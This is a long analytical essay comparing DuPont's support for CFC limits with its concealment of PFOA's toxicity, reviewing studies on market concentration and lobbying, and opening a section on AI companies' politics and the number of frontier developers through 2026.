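After British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, EPA officials began saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence. Sales of CFCs for refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam had more than replaced the lost spray-can sales, and DuPont expected CFC use to keep growing by several percent a year. Under nearly every assumption they tried, that growth would cause significant ozone loss. They concluded that producers should hold output at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

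Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, had also concluded that a strict American law was coming unless the industry acted. DuPont let the Alliance announce its support for international limits before revealing its own. Falkner writes that DuPont single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front. That is true of its alliance with the European producers, but at home DuPont took care to keep its customers' support. The Europeans suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough with substitutes, but it had only decided that year to restart the research.

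### How a limit can make a cheap product profitable

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to gain from the limits on CFCs. The two most common CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and large customers demanded big discounts. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. Making them required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in new factories, so few companies could do it, and DuPont was better placed than most. But without the limits, CFCs would stay cheap and plentiful, and nobody would buy the substitutes.

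Suppose a company sells 100 million pounds of CFCs a year at 50 cents a pound, and each pound costs 48 cents to make, so it earns $2 million a year. It also has a substitute that costs $3 a pound to make and would sell for $3.50, seven times the price of the CFC. It currently sells none of the substitute.

Now suppose governments cap CFC production and make clear they will end it. Customers start to leave, because no manufacturer wants to design a product around a chemical it may not be able to get. Say 60 million pounds of the demand goes to water-based cleaners, other gases and recycled CFCs, and 40 million pounds goes to the substitute. The company sells less than half as much as before, but it earns 50 cents a pound, or $20 million. If the new factory costs $10 million a year, the company is left with $10 million, five times its earlier profit.

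CFCs also become more profitable during the phase-out, because their price can rise towards that of the substitute while they are scarce. At $1 a pound, the company earns 52 cents on each pound instead of 2 cents.

The customers had little reason to fight the switch. For a $600 refrigerator containing two pounds of CFCs, it would raise the cost of the chemical from $1 to $7, adding 1 percent to the price. Manufacturers cared more about timing, because they wanted to switch when they were already introducing new models, without making existing equipment useless.

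The scheme fails if only one country acts. If a quarter of the company's customers live in the country with the ban, it sells 10 million pounds of the substitute and earns $5 million, which is too little to pay for the factory. It also loses a quarter of its CFC sales, while foreign competitors keep theirs. American producers had already had this experience with spray cans. DuPont's support for the treaty depended partly on American officials' assurances that no provision would give the Europeans an advantage.

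### Science, alarm and diplomacy

Science did not compel governments to sign the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Scientists had still not settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The strongest evidence, from aircraft that found chlorine monoxide there, arrived almost immediately after the signing, and the report that established a decline in ozone over much of the world came out in March 1988. Steed and McFarland's projections plainly had some influence inside DuPont, which said it had followed the science. Diplomats also credited science, along with far-sighted negotiators, and Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, spoke of a "new era of environmental statesmanship". Grundmann is sceptical of accounts that put scientists in charge.

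Public alarm fits the timing better. People had pictured the ozone layer as slowly wearing thin, and now they heard that it had a hole. The profit motive cannot explain the date, because prices had been flat and possible substitutes known since the 1970s, and DuPont had let its research lapse in the early 1980s. Alarm and the threat of an American law explain why DuPont moved in 1986. The prospect of selling substitutes helps explain why it moved towards a limit on CFCs while it was fighting limits on lead.

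Grundmann also stresses trade. American producers complained that the spray-can ban had given Europeans an unfair advantage, and the US government raised the complaint in the negotiations. This explains well why American companies changed before European ones, and it fits Maxwell and Briscoe's account. They too conclude that politics, science and economics were all necessary, although a single case can hardly prove that any one of them was necessary.

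The evidence about DuPont's motives is thinner than it looks. Maxwell and Briscoe relied on published prices, public statements and help from DuPont officials. Those officials told them that expiring patents, which outsiders often cite, had nothing to do with the decision. Another DuPont official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week in 1988 when the company decided to stop making CFCs. He may well be right about that week, since DuPont had worked out the commercial case two years earlier.

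DuPont also wanted to phase out CFCs over twenty or thirty years, while the EPA favoured a phase-out within ten. In 1987 DuPont maintained that the science justified a limit on production but not an immediate cut. Its support helped make the Montreal Protocol possible, but it accepted the treaty's 50 percent cut partly to avoid an American law that it expected to be stricter.

### The producers after Montreal

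The March 1988 report found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the only industry member of the panel behind it. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. Its head of external affairs had argued that a competitor would announce first if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit. A manager at ICI was unimpressed and said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually go.

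The announcement still mattered, because governments learned from it that the market leader thought replacement was possible. In London in June 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Developing countries asked for access to the new technology and got a fund to help pay for the change. But the other governments refused to make companies license their patents, so the substitutes stayed mostly with the large producers. In 1991 DuPont urged the EPA to go faster, and President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline up to the end of 1995.

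Falkner attributes much of the producers' influence to what they knew. Governments never seriously considered looking for substitutes themselves, so they relied on the companies to tell them what was feasible. The companies disagreed about that. DuPont and Atochem invested in both HFCs, which contain no chlorine, and HCFCs, transitional chemicals that contain chlorine but do less damage to ozone than CFCs. ICI moved more decisively to HFCs. By the early 1990s, European governments other than France were pressing for an early end to some transitional chemicals, while the United States was more reluctant. This was nearly the reverse of their positions in the 1980s, and it suggests that a few companies' investments can shape what a government asks for in a negotiation.

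DuPont got less than it had hoped for. It planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with HCFCs, but in 1990 Congress limited them and provided for an eventual ban on the most common one. Congress also taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs. DuPont also lost the electronics companies, which had bought its most profitable remaining CFC. Maxwell and Briscoe give no figure for what DuPont finally earned, so their argument is about what it expected in 1986.

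### What 3M and DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont used PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid), which its staff called C8, to stabilise the chemical reaction that makes Teflon. PFOA belongs to the PFAS, a family of thousands of chemicals that hardly break down in nature because their carbon–fluorine bonds are so strong. 3M made PFOA and supplied it to DuPont from 1951, and DuPont used it at its Washington Works plant on the Ohio River in West Virginia. By 2003 more than 1.7 million pounds had escaped through the plant's smokestacks and outflow pipes and from the landfills where DuPont buried waste.

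Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, compared 39 internal company documents with the published science. The documents run from 1961 to 2006, and Robert Bilott, a lawyer who sued DuPont, obtained them through the courts. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, worked through a much larger set. Together they give this sequence:

| Year | What company staff found |
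|---|---|
| 1961 | DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that chemicals used to make Teflon enlarged rats' livers at low doses |
| 1970 | DuPont staff recorded that PFOA was highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed |
| 1978 | A DuPont doctor noticed unusual liver results among exposed workers |
| 1979 | Two dogs died after a single dose in DuPont's laboratory |
| 1981 | 3M told DuPont of eye defects in unborn rats; two babies of DuPont workers had defects of the eyes or nose |
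| 1984 | DuPont found PFOA in tap water near the plant |
| 1988 to 1990 | DuPont learned that PFOA caused tumours in rats |
| 1994 | A DuPont report recommended looking into less toxic replacements |

DuPont dismissed worrying liver results from 1978 after having two outside laboratories retest the samples. The laboratories' measurements rose and fell together, but each laboratory defined the normal range differently. DuPont adopted the looser definition and decided that it had no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

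The births in 1981 are harder to interpret. Gaber and colleagues count eight pregnancies, while Shapira and Zingales count seven, and two babies with birth defects in such a small group could be a coincidence. But the defects resembled those in the rats, and under DuPont's own guidelines a rate of one in five was alarming. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit and told employees that it knew of no evidence that the chemical had caused birth defects.

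Gaber and colleagues estimate that the companies had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before the public did. Outsiders also did not know that people near the plant were drinking the chemical. Gaber and colleagues write, less carefully, that the companies knew of the toxicity forty years before the public health community. This seems too long, because 3M's medical director published a report of fluorine compounds in workers' blood in 1980, and other scientists published animal studies showing liver damage during the 1980s.

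The cigarette companies had spent decades disputing published research, but Gaber and colleagues conclude that 3M and DuPont relied more on "the production of silence". As one supplier and one large customer, they could do this without a joint research council because hardly anybody else was studying the chemical. But *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites internal industry documents about a plan to "command the science" on PFAS, so silence was not the whole strategy. The 39 documents are also a small collection, and they come from a lawsuit against one of the companies.

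### The meeting of May 1984

In 1984 DuPont sent employees to collect tap water from their homes and from public places near the plant, and some samples contained PFOA. In May the heads of its business units met at headquarters with the company's chief toxicologist and legal staff. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it and install equipment to cut emissions, or keep using it as before. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but they chose the third option and then more than doubled production.

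Shapira and Zingales calculated whether this was profitable. According to the memo from the meeting, profits of $100 million to $200 million a year were at stake, and an incinerator that would have destroyed much of the PFOA would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The incinerator's total cost through 2013 comes to $18.8 million in 1984 money. Shapira and Zingales estimated the harm to the health of the 70,000 people nearby at $369 million or more, so the incinerator was clearly worth buying for society.

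DuPont would have compared the cost of the incinerator with the penalties it might face. By 2017 it had paid about $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and medical programmes. Most of that came more than twenty years after the meeting, and a payment that far away is worth much less today. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8 percent a year, it comes to about $100 million. If p is the chance of being caught, the incinerator pays for itself only if

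p × $100 million > $18.8 million, or p > 19 percent.

Later payments hardly change the result. In 2023 DuPont and two companies that had split off from it agreed to pay American water suppliers $1.185 billion. Discounted over 39 years, that settlement adds about $31 million and lowers the threshold to about 14 percent.

Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's managers would have put the odds of being caught below 19 percent, because the company was caught only through a series of lucky events. The farmers who first sued, after their cattle died, found Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, through a family connection. DuPont's lawyers wrote candid emails before they understood that a court could demand them. West Virginia had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team then used settlement money to pay residents for blood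 samples, and 65,000 people took part.

The calculation leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation. Including it would have made the incinerator look better. The calculation also assumes that the incinerator would have prevented all the penalties, though DuPont had already been releasing PFOA for 33 years. It shows that polluting could have been profitable, but nobody knows what odds the managers had in mind. Shapira and Zingales concede that the documents do not clearly show that anyone intended harm. According to the memo, those at the meeting agreed that PFOA was not a hazard at low levels. But they also knew that it stayed in the body and the environment, and in 1991 executives put off a further health study until "after we are sued".

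The Toxic Substances Control Act, which DuPont had helped to draft, made it easier for companies to stay silent about PFOA. The law exempted chemicals already in use in 1976 from the review that new ones faced. The EPA could not restrict an old chemical, or even require tests, without evidence of a substantial risk, and the evidence on PFOA was in the companies' files. Companies had to report such risks, but many did not. When the EPA offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, it received about 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

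West Virginia was no stricter. An official who signed the state's first agreement with DuPont over PFOA later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out. Shapira and Zingales suggest that a chemist at the state agency might have had no prospective employer nearby other than DuPont. If so, DuPont's importance as a local employer mattered as much as its share of any product market.

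### 3M leaves and DuPont takes over

In 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOA and its close relative PFOS. A DuPont lawyer, Bernard Reilly, explained in an email that the chemical in 3M's Scotchgard was too persistent and was getting into people's blood. 3M stopped supplying DuPont in 2001, and DuPont began making PFOA itself.

After Liggett broke with the other cigarette companies in 1997, those companies were negotiating with the states within weeks. 3M's exit from PFOA production had no such effect, even though 3M was the main producer and Liggett had only 2 percent of the cigarette market. DuPont needed PFOA for a profitable product and knew enough chemistry to make it without 3M. A factory that supplies most of a chemical is a convenient place for a government to stop production, but only if a law also prevents the factory's customers from making the chemical themselves,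 and the EPA had no such rule.

### The agreement of 2006

DuPont settled with the farmers in 2001. Their neighbours sued over their drinking water, and in 2004 DuPont agreed to pay for an independent panel of scientists to study the health effects. The same year, the EPA took action against the company for failing to report what it knew. DuPont settled that case in December 2005 for $10.25 million, then the largest civil penalty under American environmental law, and about $6.2 million in environmental projects. Together these came to less than 2 percent of the $1 billion a year that DuPont took in from products that depended on PFOA.

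The EPA had been negotiating with the industry over missing data since 2003, according to its archived page *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)*. In January 2006 the agency asked eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, to cut PFOA in their emissions and products by 95 percent by 2010 and to work towards eliminating it by 2015. All eight had agreed by 1 March. They normally measured their cuts against 2000 levels and published their progress every October.

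All eight companies later said they had met the goals, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the programme. Most switched to other chemicals, and some left the business. DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013. These claims rest on the companies' own figures, and the companies gave the EPA some of the details in confidence. Blood tests offer an independent check. In the government's national samples, the average level of PFOA in Americans' blood fell from about 4 micrograms per litre in 2007–08 to about 2 in 2013–14. 3M's earlier withdrawal probably accounts for some of the fall, because PFOA takes years to leave the body.

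Dealing with only eight companies helped the EPA. All eight answered in about two months, whereas a rule under the 1976 law would have required evidence the agency was still trying to collect. But the agreement did not bind other companies, which could still make or import PFOA. Its clear targets and yearly reports at least made it stronger than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme.

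The companies could also choose their own replacements for PFOA. DuPont chose GenX, a chemical from the same family. It should stay in the body for less time than PFOA, but scientists have not determined its long-term effects.

### Lawsuits and rules up to 2026

In 2012 the scientific panel linked PFOA to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. About 3,500 people with these conditions sued. After juries awarded between $1.6 million and $12.5 million in the first few cases, DuPont settled the rest for $670.7 million in February 2017. In 2023 DuPont and its former divisions settled with the water suppliers, and 3M agreed to pay the suppliers at least $10.3 billion.

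Federal limits did not come until 2024, when the EPA capped PFOA and PFOS in drinking water at 4 parts per trillion each and gave suppliers until 2029 to comply. DuPont had once set itself a limit of 1 part per billion, which is 1,000 parts per trillion. When water near the plant exceeded that limit, the company replaced it with one 150 times as high.

In May 2026 the EPA proposed to give water suppliers until 2031 to comply and to drop its limits on some other PFAS, including GenX. In January the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had refused to strike those limits down without a full hearing. The court heard the case on 18 September, according to *PFAS in Drinking Water*, a tracker run by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

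In August 2026, the same court upheld the EPA's 2024 listing of PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which lets the agency make companies pay for cleaning them up. The waste industry's trade association and the US Chamber of Commerce had sued to overturn the listing, as Quinn (2026) reported in *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA’s PFAS hazardous designation*. Water suppliers still worry that they will be liable for chemicals they only filtered out, according to Westerling, in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's Hazardous Substance Designation For PFOA, PFOS*. Much of the opposition to these rules now comes from landfill owners and water suppliers, which never made PFOA. They are among the thousands of organisations that inherited part of the cost after a few producers kept quiet for decades.

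### The two products compared

The six conditions from the theory section look like this for DuPont at three points:

| Condition | CFCs, 1986 | PFOA, 1984 | PFOA, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can profit from the rule | Yes, by selling substitutes | No | Unclear |
| Interests differ among producers | Yes, between Americans and Europeans | Little sign of it | Yes, 3M had already left |
| Product is a small part of revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
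| Independent evidence exists | Yes | Very little | Some, and growing |
| Worse law or liability threatens | Yes | Only remotely | Yes |
| Compliance can be checked | Yes | Not by outsiders | Partly |
| What DuPont did | Supported limits | Kept quiet and expanded | Accepted a phase-out |

DuPont had the same headquarters, the same skill in dealing with Washington and the same national laws in both cases, and the meeting on PFOA took place only two years before the change on CFCs. Calling the company enlightened or reckless therefore does not help much to explain why it acted differently. Rome (2019), in *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism*, finds a similar mixture after 1989, when a new chief executive made the environment a priority. DuPont became much cleaner overall but kept a poor record in some areas.

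The size of the business does not explain the difference either. The world's CFC producers together sold about $1 billion a year, and DuPont's products made with PFOA later brought in about the same. DuPont's total sales were more than $25 billion a year in both periods, so it could have survived the loss of either business.

The other five conditions all differed between CFCs in 1986 and PFOA in 1984, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. With CFCs, DuPont could sell a replacement, American and European producers wanted different things, outsiders could measure the chemicals in the air, a law was coming, and inspectors could count what the factories made. Fairbrother and Bartley (2024) argue in *Tackling toxins* for studying how regulators' scrutiny and industrial reform combine, and these two cases support that approach.

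The timing of DuPont's decisions narrows the possible explanations a little. In 1980 DuPont fought regulation of CFCs despite independent evidence and a threatened law, although the law was only American and the ozone loss was still a forecast. 3M's departure in 2000 did not change DuPont's position on PFOA. DuPont accepted a phase-out in the 2006 agreement, shortly after lawsuits, published documents and an EPA penalty. It seems that a company can accept a phase-out without any clear profit from it, but DuPont took 22 years after the 1984 meeting to do so. On CFCs, where it expected to gain, it changed its position about a year after scientists reported the ozone hole.

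The two products also differed in ways that the six conditions leave out. CFCs were an ingredient that other companies bought, so Johnson Wax could publicly refuse to use them. PFOA was a processing chemical that most customers had never heard of, so nobody could boycott it. Ozone loss threatened everyone, including legislators, while the worst PFOA pollution was in a few towns along the Ohio River.

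The evidence is also uneven. Lawsuits opened DuPont's files on PFOA, so historians can read what its managers wrote to one another. For CFCs, they have mostly what officials chose to tell researchers afterwards. DuPont's conduct on CFCs might look worse if a court had opened the Freon division's files.

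## Statistical studies of concentration and lobbying

Case histories can show how a few companies block a safety rule but not how often, because historians mostly study industries that somebody has already exposed. Suppose 40 concentrated industries and 400 unconcentrated ones each face a proposed safety rule, and a quarter of each group blocks it, so concentration makes no difference. A historian who studies the ten concentrated industries that blocked their rules will find a few powerful companies behind every blocked rule, and may never hear of the thirty concentrated industries that didn't block theirs.

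This problem, called selection bias, can also affect statistical studies. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Reveals New Link Between Concentration and Corporate Lobbying* summarises a report which found that dominant companies in the internet, pharmaceutical, and oil and gas industries lobbied more as their industries became more concentrated. The group campaigns against monopolies, and all three industries are well known for their political influence, so the finding may not hold for companies that make elevators or cardboard boxes.

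A better method is to study thousands of companies chosen without regard to how they behaved. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 made this possible in the United States by requiring organisations that lobby the federal government to report roughly how much they spend.

### Lobbying after a merger

A merger increases concentration on a known date, so researchers can compare lobbying before and after it. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, made this comparison for about 15,000 companies, most of them publicly traded, from 1999 to 2017. They matched the companies with records of mergers, federal lobbying and donations from corporate political action committees (PACs), the funds through which companies give money to candidates.

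A merged company would probably lobby more than either of its parts simply because it is bigger. The economists therefore combined the partners' lobbying spending for the years before the merger. If companies that spent $100,000 and $50,000 merged in 2008, they are treated as one company that spent $150,000 before the merger, and later spending counts as an increase only if it exceeds that amount.

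Companies choose when to merge, so whatever led to a merger might also have led to more lobbying. The economists tried two ways around this. One was to compare each unit before and after the merger, with companies that did not merge as a control group. They controlled for revenue, trends in each industry and each company's habits over the four-year election cycle. By this method, the average merger raised lobbying spending by about $70,000 per half-year.

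The other method uses the fact that mergers come in waves. A company that earned most of its revenue in an industry where many companies were merging was more likely to merge itself, whatever its own plans. The economists used these waves to predict mergers and found that a predicted merger raised lobbying spending by $142,000 to $179,000 per half-year. This method assumes that whatever started a wave did not also give companies a new reason to lobby, which is doubtful when the wave began with a change in the law, as some do. The estimates may also be higher because waves mostly draw in large companies.

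Together the two methods give a range of about $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15 to 35 percent of the merging companies' average spending. A short account of the study by Cowgill and colleagues on a Harvard Law School website gives the same dollar range per year, but the paper's tables are per half-year.

The rise was concentrated among large companies. By the first method, it was about $66,000 for companies with above-median revenue and $16,000 for the rest, though the smaller figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The rise was larger when the merging companies were in the same industry, and shrank by about $8,000 for each additional industry they spanned. Trade associations spent $154,000 to $209,000 more per half-year after each merger in their industry. PAC donations rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and not in every version of the analysis.

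Some companies began lobbying only after they merged. At the start of the period, 8 percent of the companies lobbied. A merger made a company more likely to set up its own lobbying team, by about 1.5 percentage points under the first method and about 7 under the second.

The economists also checked two other explanations. Companies might lobby to get a merger approved, but lobbying spending hardly rose in the six months before a merger. A merged company might also lobby to defend itself against the hostile politicians it attracts, but executives did not spend a larger share of their calls with investors on political risk after a merger.

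This is good evidence that mergers increase lobbying, at least among large American companies. But the average increase is small, between $140,000 and $360,000 a year. By comparison, the cigarette companies spent over $43 million on lobbying in the first half of 1998, when they were fighting Senator McCain's bill.

### Why a merger makes lobbying pay better

Olson's explanation would be that companies free ride less when there are fewer of them. In a model by Cowgill and colleagues, no company free rides, but lobbying still earns companies less when they compete, because competition passes part of the gain on to customers.

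Suppose a product costs $1 to make. The first customers would pay $11 for it, and the price falls by $1 for every thousand units on the market. Two identical companies sell it, and each chooses how much to produce. An official can keep out a competing product, which raises what customers will pay. Both companies then produce more to win the new sales, which pushes the price partway back down. A merged company has no rival to outsell, so it raises production by less and keeps more of the gain.

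The official would prefer not to grant any protection, so the companies have to make up for it with donations, useful information or other favours. Say that protection worth $1 a unit costs them $500 to get and that the cost rises with the square of the amount, so $2 of protection costs $2,000. They ask for more until the next bit costs more than it earns. The model's formulas then give these results:

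| | Two rivals together | Merged company |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without protection | $22,200 | $25,000 |
| Gain from the first $1 of protection | $4,700 | $5,250 |
| Protection they pay for | $8 a unit | $10 a unit |
| Spending on lobbying | $32,000 | $50,000 |

Lobbying rises by more than half, even though the same two companies are serving the same customers. If setting up a lobbying office also costs a fixed sum, some companies will find lobbying worthwhile only after they merge.

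The model deals with rules that help an industry, such as tariffs on imports. The same arithmetic seems to apply to a safety rule that costs an industry money, because avoiding a $1 cost is worth as much as gaining $1 from a tariff. If so, a merged company would fight the safety rule harder than the two companies did before merging.

The result can reverse when a rule divides competitors. If the market leader is lobbying for a rule and a challenger is lobbying against it, a merger between them ends the disagreement, and both can stop spending. In an earlier version of the paper, released in 2023, Cowgill and colleagues concluded that in theory a merger could raise or lower lobbying. A fall in lobbying after a merger may not help a safety regulator. In 1983 the oil refiners Exxon and Texaco defended limits on lead against small refiners that wanted looser ones. If the large companies had owned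 the small ones, the industry might have spent less on the dispute, and the EPA might have had no refiner on its side.

### Studies that do not find the link

McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, examined federal lobbying over the same years and came to a nearly opposite conclusion. They tested whether a few organisations dominate lobbying in sectors where a few companies dominate sales, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure the concentration of both lobbying money and sales. They found no positive link between the two, and in some versions of the analysis lobbying was spread more evenly where sales were more concentrated.

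McCarty and Shahshahani tested a prediction that the legal scholar Tim Wu draws from Olson. If companies in concentrated industries free ride less, those industries should spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero.

The third test followed individual companies. When a company's revenue grew by 10 percent, its lobbying grew by 5 to 7 percent, and the pattern was the same for the four largest companies in each sector. At the higher rate, a company that doubles its revenue spends about 60 percent more on lobbying. So if only size mattered, two equal companies that each spent $100,000 would spend about $160,000 after merging. The merger study suggests that they would spend between $230,000 and $270,000.

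The two studies mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. If a merger leads every company in an industry to lobby more, total spending goes up, but the largest spenders' share may not change. A company can also double its revenue because its whole market is growing, without losing any competitors, whereas in Cowgill and colleagues' model, lobbying rises because a competitor disappears.

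The test of Wu's prediction more directly challenges the idea that concentration helps companies organise, but its data are weak. Official concentration figures are so infrequent that the test had to use each one for several years, so its 211 data points rest on only about 34 measurements. It also had no usable figures for eight of the economy's twenty sectors, including manufacturing, which covers every product in the case histories, from leaded gasoline to PFOA. The remaining sectors, such as finance, are so broad that an average reveals little about any one product.

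The merger study is better evidence on what happens when competitors disappear, because it follows the same companies over time. McCarty and Shahshahani are more convincing that big companies do not automatically crowd everyone else out of lobbying. In a typical year, only about 39 of the 100 companies that spent the most on lobbying were also among the 100 largest by revenue. Of the big technology companies they examined, Apple often had the highest revenue after 2010, but from 2012 it spent less on lobbying than all the others except Twitter.

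### Lobbying alone or through an association

Lobbying records can also mislead because companies often lobby through trade associations, and the reports do not show which member paid for what. Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, studied how American manufacturers lobbied on trade policy between 1999 and 2001. Individual companies did more than 90 percent of the lobbying in about half of the industries, and associations did that much in 15 to 20 percent of them. Individual companies did a larger share in concentrated industries and in industries whose products were hard to substitute for one another.

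This seems odd under Olson's theory, since industries with many competitors should find it hardest to cooperate. Bombardini and Trebbi explain it by what each company would gain alone. If a steelmaker wins a tariff that covers only foreign copies of its own steel, it cannot raise its price much, because customers will switch to another American steelmaker. It would rather have a tariff on all steel, and it needs the other steelmakers' help to get one. A company with a distinctive product can raise its price without losing many customers, so it lobbies for its own tariff.

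Moving from easily substitutable products to distinctive ones raised the share of lobbying done by individual companies by a modest amount, about 4 to 6 percentage points. This effect may not carry over to safety, because a safety rule usually covers every brand at once. The cigarette companies, for example, sold heavily advertised brands in a very concentrated market and still fought regulation together.

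Associations could also help explain the negative link in McCarty and Shahshahani's results. If small companies in competitive sectors lobby through one large association, lobbying there will look concentrated. They reject this explanation, arguing that associations' share of spending hardly varies with concentration. But the table they cite lists revenue, not concentration, as the variable tested, which may be a labelling mistake.

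### Political power can also create concentration

All of this assumes that concentration comes before political influence. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) models a market in which market power and political power reinforce each other, but only up to a point. *The Understated Relationship Between Market Dominance and Political Influence* (ProMarket, 2022) explains the reasoning. A politician protects one company from its rivals in return for a share of the profits. The rivals stop investing and fall behind, until the company is so far ahead that it no longer needs protection. To stay useful, the politician would then let the rivals back in. The company expects this and invests less to avoid getting too far ahead. Customers get high prices and a product that hardly improves.

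The model is purely theoretical, but it suggests two reasons for caution about the statistics. Concentration and lobbying could be linked because lobbying keeps competitors out, as the 1998 tobacco settlement helped to do. A company that is far enough ahead may also have little use for politicians, so lobbying might rise with market power and then level off or fall. A study that tests for a steady rise could miss this pattern.

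### Money does not show which side a company took

None of these studies shows what companies were lobbying for, which is a larger problem for the question of safety. Federal law does not require lobbyists to disclose whether a client supported or opposed a bill. A merged company that spent an extra $100,000 may have fought a safety rule, asked for one that would burden its competitors, or lobbied on taxes. Cowgill and colleagues say that they do not know which policies the extra lobbying concerned, and that industry-supported rules can help or hurt consumers.

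Total lobbying spending also doesn't show when companies shift money from one issue to another. In 2009, when Congress was debating a major health care law, lobbying on health issues jumped, but McCarty and Shahshahani found that the health industry's overall share of lobbying barely changed. Companies mostly shifted money from other issues. An industry could fight a safety rule the same way without spending more.

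A group that spends little on lobbying is not necessarily weak. Farm organisations spent less than any other sector, and McCarty and Shahshahani suspect this is because hardly anybody opposed them. Lobbying records also would not have shown DuPont's silence about PFOA, and they do not include money given to independent election groups, such as those that AI companies and their executives have financed.

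Researchers also disagree about whether lobbying changes the result. McCarty and Shahshahani cite many studies in which companies that spend more get more from the government. Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024), in *CHORUS*, describe more mixed findings. One well-known study found that a group's resources had little relationship to its success, another found that business groups had more influence than groups representing ordinary citizens, and others found that state policy mostly follows public opinion.

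Hall and colleagues have assembled some of the missing information on which side lobbyists take. Several states require lobbyists to state their positions on bills, or publish the positions of people who testify. The CHORUS collection has more than 13 million positions on bills in 17 state legislatures, some going back 25 years. For Congress, *Large-N Bill Positions Data from MapLight.org* (2020) describes about 130,000 positions that the transparency group MapLight recorded between 2005 and 2018. MapLight's research methods affect which positions it found. Researchers have also begun using language models to infer positions from the text of federal lobbying reports.

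*Data driven look at lobbying* (2025), by UHERO, an economic research group at the University of Hawaii, coded the positions of organisations on bills in Hawaii's legislature. Some organisations, including major corporations and trade associations, almost always filed comments without clearly supporting or opposing the bill. UHERO suggests that they may do this to influence a bill without taking a firm stand. Counting only support and opposition would therefore miss some of the most important companies.

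### A study that could settle the question

To test whether concentration leads to blocking, researchers would have to start with a list of hazards rather than a list of famous disputes or bills. There was hardly a serious attempt to limit leaded gasoline between 1926 and 1965, so a study of bills would have recorded no blocking in the years when the industry was most successful at preventing regulation.

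For each hazard, the researcher would record the producers' market shares in the year when independent scientists first reported harm. People who did not know the outcome would judge which of the six conditions held at that time. The researcher would then measure how many years passed before a binding rule, how much weaker that rule was than the first proposal, and whether the harm fell.

Knowing which positions companies took would help explain these results. The state records could show whether two companies that disagreed about a safety rule took the same side after they merged, and whether one company backed a rule in a state where it sold a substitute and opposed it elsewhere. These comparisons would test the effect of concentration on positions much more directly than existing studies do.

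The sample would still be small. In 42 American industries, the four largest companies hold at least 80 percent of the market. If all 42 faced a safety rule and half of them blocked it, the true rate of blocking could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent. Studying single products instead of whole industries would add cases, but nobody publishes the market shares this would require. The list would also omit any hazard that a company had kept secret, as DuPont did with PFOA in 1984.

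## AI companies' political record, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have publicly stated their positions on safety rules, which lobbying reports do not show, and their executives and investors have funded political campaigns on opposing sides. The industry is also a useful case because the companies' choices are on record before anyone can tell how dangerous their products will turn out to be, whereas historians studied cigarettes and PFOA after the harm was clear.

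### How many frontier developers there are

Frontier developers train the most capable general AI models. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count "three, maybe three and a half" of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five" (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). Six months later Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as having the most advanced models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

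The best count of dominant AI companies in late 2026 is probably three, or five if Meta and SpaceX's AI business qualify. Both numbers are lower than the six companies that sold nearly all American cigarettes in 1953.

### The case for having few developers

A government can review dangerous products individually only if there are few of them. Suppose five developers each release four important models a year, and a team of experts needs 30 days to test each one. That is 600 days of work a year, which two teams can do. With 500 developers, it would be 60,000 days and take about 165 teams.

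The American government already deals directly with a few AI companies over the safety of new models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for voluntary government reviews of new frontier models, with 30 days for each. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The government also put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for 18 days because of what they could do in cyberattacks. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes both episodes. Officials would probably struggle to work this way with hundreds of companies.

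The equipment for training AI also comes from very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most AI chips. Three companies control about two thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

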